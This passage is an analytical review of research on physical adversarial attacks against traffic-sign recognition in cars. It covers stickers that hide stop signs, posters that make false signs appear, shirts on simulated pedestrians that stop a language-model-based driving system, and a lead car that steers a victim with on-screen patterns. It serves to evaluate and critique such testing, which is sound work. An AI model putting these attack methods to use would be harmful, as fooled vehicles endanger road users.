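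An attack can fail if it is weak over just one range of distances. The stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would almost certainly have detected the sign at that closer range and stored it.

Appearing attacks had higher success rates at the system level than frame by frame. The appearing version of SIB had about a third of the hiding version's per-frame success rate against YOLO v3, but its SysAA was 87.6 per cent, almost twice the hiding version's SysHA. A tester comparing per-frame rates would have wrongly judged the hiding version the greater threat. A large per-frame improvement can also add little to SysAA. One technique for making a false stop sign work at more distances raised the average per-frame rate from below 70 to above 80 per cent, but SysAA rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent because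 the simpler version already succeeded somewhere on nearly every approach.

### How far to trust the formulas

The memorising time t is unknown. The parked cars memorised a sign they saw for one second, so t is at most about a second for them, but it could be a single frame. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the results for every t from 0.05 to 1 second, in steps of 0.05, and for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. For SIB at 30 miles an hour, the formula gives about 0.1 per cent if t is 0.05 seconds and about 70 per cent if it is one second, so the reported average of 45.1 per cent is not a prediction for any particular car.

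The formula also makes two opposite assumptions about correlation. It uses a per-frame rate as the chance of success in a whole stretch, which is correct if all frames in the stretch share the same outcome. It then multiplies the chances for each stretch together, which is correct if each stretch is independent of the next. Nothing would make misses perfectly correlated within one second but unrelated to misses in the next.

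In the example with f = 0.9 at 5 miles an hour, the system-level rate is 90 per cent instead of 24 if a sticker that works at the start of a drive works all the way. If every frame is independent, the rate is practically zero when the car needs only one detection. It is close to 100 per cent when the car needs an unbroken second of detections, because a detector that finds the sign in one frame out of ten will almost never find it in 20 or 30 in a row.

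Both formulas also leave out when the car detects the sign. That is reasonable for a system that only displays signs, but a car travelling at 30 miles an hour cannot stop for a stop sign it detects at 8 metres. SIB, for example, hid the sign in at least 99 per cent of frames beyond 15 metres, and the weaker ranges that lowered its SysHA to 45.1 per cent were all closer than that. If the car has to begin braking at 15 metres, detecting the sign any closer is too late, and the attack would probably succeed on almost every approach.

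### Does memory explain the failures on real cars?

The formulas show that memory could defeat many hiding attacks, but the results for individual cars give little evidence that it did so in the car test.

| Car | Remembered a hidden sign for 60 seconds | Successful stop-sign attacks | Successful speed-limit attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | Not supported |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
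| C3 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | Not supported | 0 of 6 |

Every attack failed on C1, which has no memory, and the only two successes were on a car that has it. If memory were the main obstacle, the attacks should have done best on C1. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

The results for C1 do not rule out memory either. The shortest gap in the memory test was 20 seconds, so C1 might still keep a sign in memory for five or ten seconds. The scoring may also have lowered the attacks' success rate, because a stop-sign attack counted as a failure if C1 displayed the sign before passing it. Even without memory, a brief detection during the approach may have been enough to make an attack fail.

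Poor transfer between detectors is a simpler explanation. A pattern designed on YOLO v5 may have no effect on the unknown detector in a car, in which case the detector finds the sign in every frame and memory makes no difference. The results on C2 fit this explanation, since both attacks succeeded with one stand-in detector and failed with another. The successes also suggest that the working stickers hid the sign almost completely. Each attack succeeded three times out of three. By the formula, with a memorising time of one second and a detection distance of 30 metres, an attack needs a 95 per cent success rate in each stretch to have even a 50 per cent chance of success at 5 miles an hour.

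As evidence for the role of memory, Wang and colleagues cite a test on six open detectors that the attacks were not designed for. The three attacks had an average per-frame success rate of 39.1 per cent and an average SysHA of 12.6 per cent, not far from the 6.67 per cent on the cars. But they calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 miles an hour, and the cars drove at 5. At that speed, with the same distance and memorising time, an attack that succeeds at a uniform rate of 39 per cent would have a SysHA of about three in a million, so the similarity of the two percentages only weakly supports the formula. It is more likely that each pattern fools a few detectors almost completely and has little effect on the others.

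The number of drives limits all of these conclusions. An attack that fails on all three drives could still succeed on up to 63 per cent of drives, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and the same limit applies to the failure rate of an attack that succeeds on all three. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more drives would probably not have changed the results, because no combination gave mixed outcomes and each approach gives the detector many chances to find the sign. They also explain that testing one car took over two hours, and that the light would have changed over the course of 30 drives per combination. The consistency is reassuring, but three drives with the same print in the same afternoon sun are weak evidence about another print or another day.

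The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but their tests were narrower than that suggests. The estimate counts all sales by the five brands from which the four cars could have come, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also measured only which sign the dashboard displayed, not whether any car would brake.

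### Appearing attacks that work in time

A follow-up by a team that included some of the same researchers tested the other half of the prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. They drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, using a false 5-kilometre-an-hour limit for one car and a false "Children Crossing" sign for the other. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of drives. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next.

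This is much higher than the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks, and SysAA predicts a difference in that direction. But the posters also transferred between detectors much better than the older patterns did. In a digital test on eight detectors, their average success rate was 82.7 per cent, against 17.0 per cent for the appearing version of SIB. The higher rate on the cars could therefore be due to the cars' memory, the stronger attack, or both. Ma and colleagues also suggest that memory would raise the false stop sign's night-time success from 47.8 per cent of frames to 100 per cent at the system level, but their tests on commercial cars took place on a sunny afternoon and did not include a stop sign.

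Their simulation shows the weakness in SysAA. They had a simulated car approach false stop signs ten times for each attack and counted how often it stopped. The new poster stopped the car every time, while SIB and two versions of another earlier attack never did. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to distance. In their road videos, YOLO v3 recognised the new poster from as far as 30 metres away but SIB only from about 15 metres, which they say left the car too little time to react. By the formula, SIB's appearing attack against YOLO v3 had a system-level success rate of 87.6 per cent. The set-ups differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with the simulation results, but making a false sign appear at just any point on the approach is clearly not enough to stop a car.

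### Closed-loop tests in 2026

One study by Wang and colleagues simulated a car that reacted to what it detected, but used random draws in place of its detector's response to the sign. Their other study used real cars with real detectors, but a person drove them at a steady speed, so the cars did not react to what they detected. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes closed-loop tests from system-level tests, which run the whole driving system on a recording. System-level tests include every component but do not show where the car would go.

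Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, ran an appearing attack in a closed loop with the detector's real response. They altered a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign, and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians at a junction. The car used SimLingo, a driving system that interprets camera images with a language model. In some tests one pedestrian wore the whole picture, and in others two pedestrians each wore half and lined up so that the halves joined in the camera's view. The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed.

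One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two standing pedestrians never stopped it either, but two walking ones stopped it in five of ten runs. Counting stop-sign reports frame by frame would have wrongly ranked the standing pair as more effective, because SimLingo reported a stop sign an average of 25.8 times per run when the two pedestrians stood still and 22.3 times when they walked. The researchers suggest that the walking pair stayed in view longer, so the car kept slowing down and was already moving slowly when it reached the junction.

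The controls weaken the case that the altered picture made the difference. Two walking pedestrians with an ordinary camellia stopped the car in three runs, and two with plain T-shirts stopped it in one. The altered picture stopped it in five, but with only ten runs each, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. The difference between five stops with walking pedestrians and none with standing ones is less likely to be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that movement matters than that the adversarial pattern does. SimLingo also produced six false reports of a stop sign per run when there were no pedestrians and no sign at the junction, and a test without a baseline would have counted these as successes.

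Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried 27 driving systems and chose SimLingo because it was the only one that stopped properly for ordinary stop signs. They suspect the others had learned to give stop signs a low priority because the competition they were built for imposes only a light penalty for running one. A hiding attack on any of those 26 might have looked very successful because the car would not have stopped properly anyway.

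Some attacks work only in a closed loop. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a car drives ahead of the victim and displays patterns on a screen. A rear-facing camera films the victim's response, and software changes the pattern to steer the victim towards a destination the attacker chooses. The paper reports high success rates against SimLingo and one other driving system. A recording cannot reproduce this attack, because the pattern in each frame depends on how the victim reacted to earlier patterns.

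Closed-loop tests also let researchers score the timing of a failure directly. *RACF* (2026) attacked a car's view of a stop sign only after the car had stably detected it, and kept the attack going through the period when the car had to brake. It counted a trial as safe only if the car braked and stopped at a sufficient distance, so late braking was a failure even if the detector had found the sign in most frames. It also varied the attack's duration and compared it with the system's reaction time, since an attack of a given length may matter only if the car has no time left to recover.

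Physical hardware introduces effects that a simulator may leave out. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the 2023 simulation as a reason for testing on real vehicles, and uses small robot cars that travel at one to two metres a second. In some tests, the attacker's software ran on the car's own computer and calculated new noise for the camera images in several steps. The noise disturbed the steering, and calculating it slowed the computer, so the car processed fewer frames per second and reacted later. A test on stored frames would have measured only the effect of the noise. The cars follow the road with a network that converts each image directly into a steering target. They have no sign detector or tracker, so these results do not show whether a printed attack on a stop sign would work against either.
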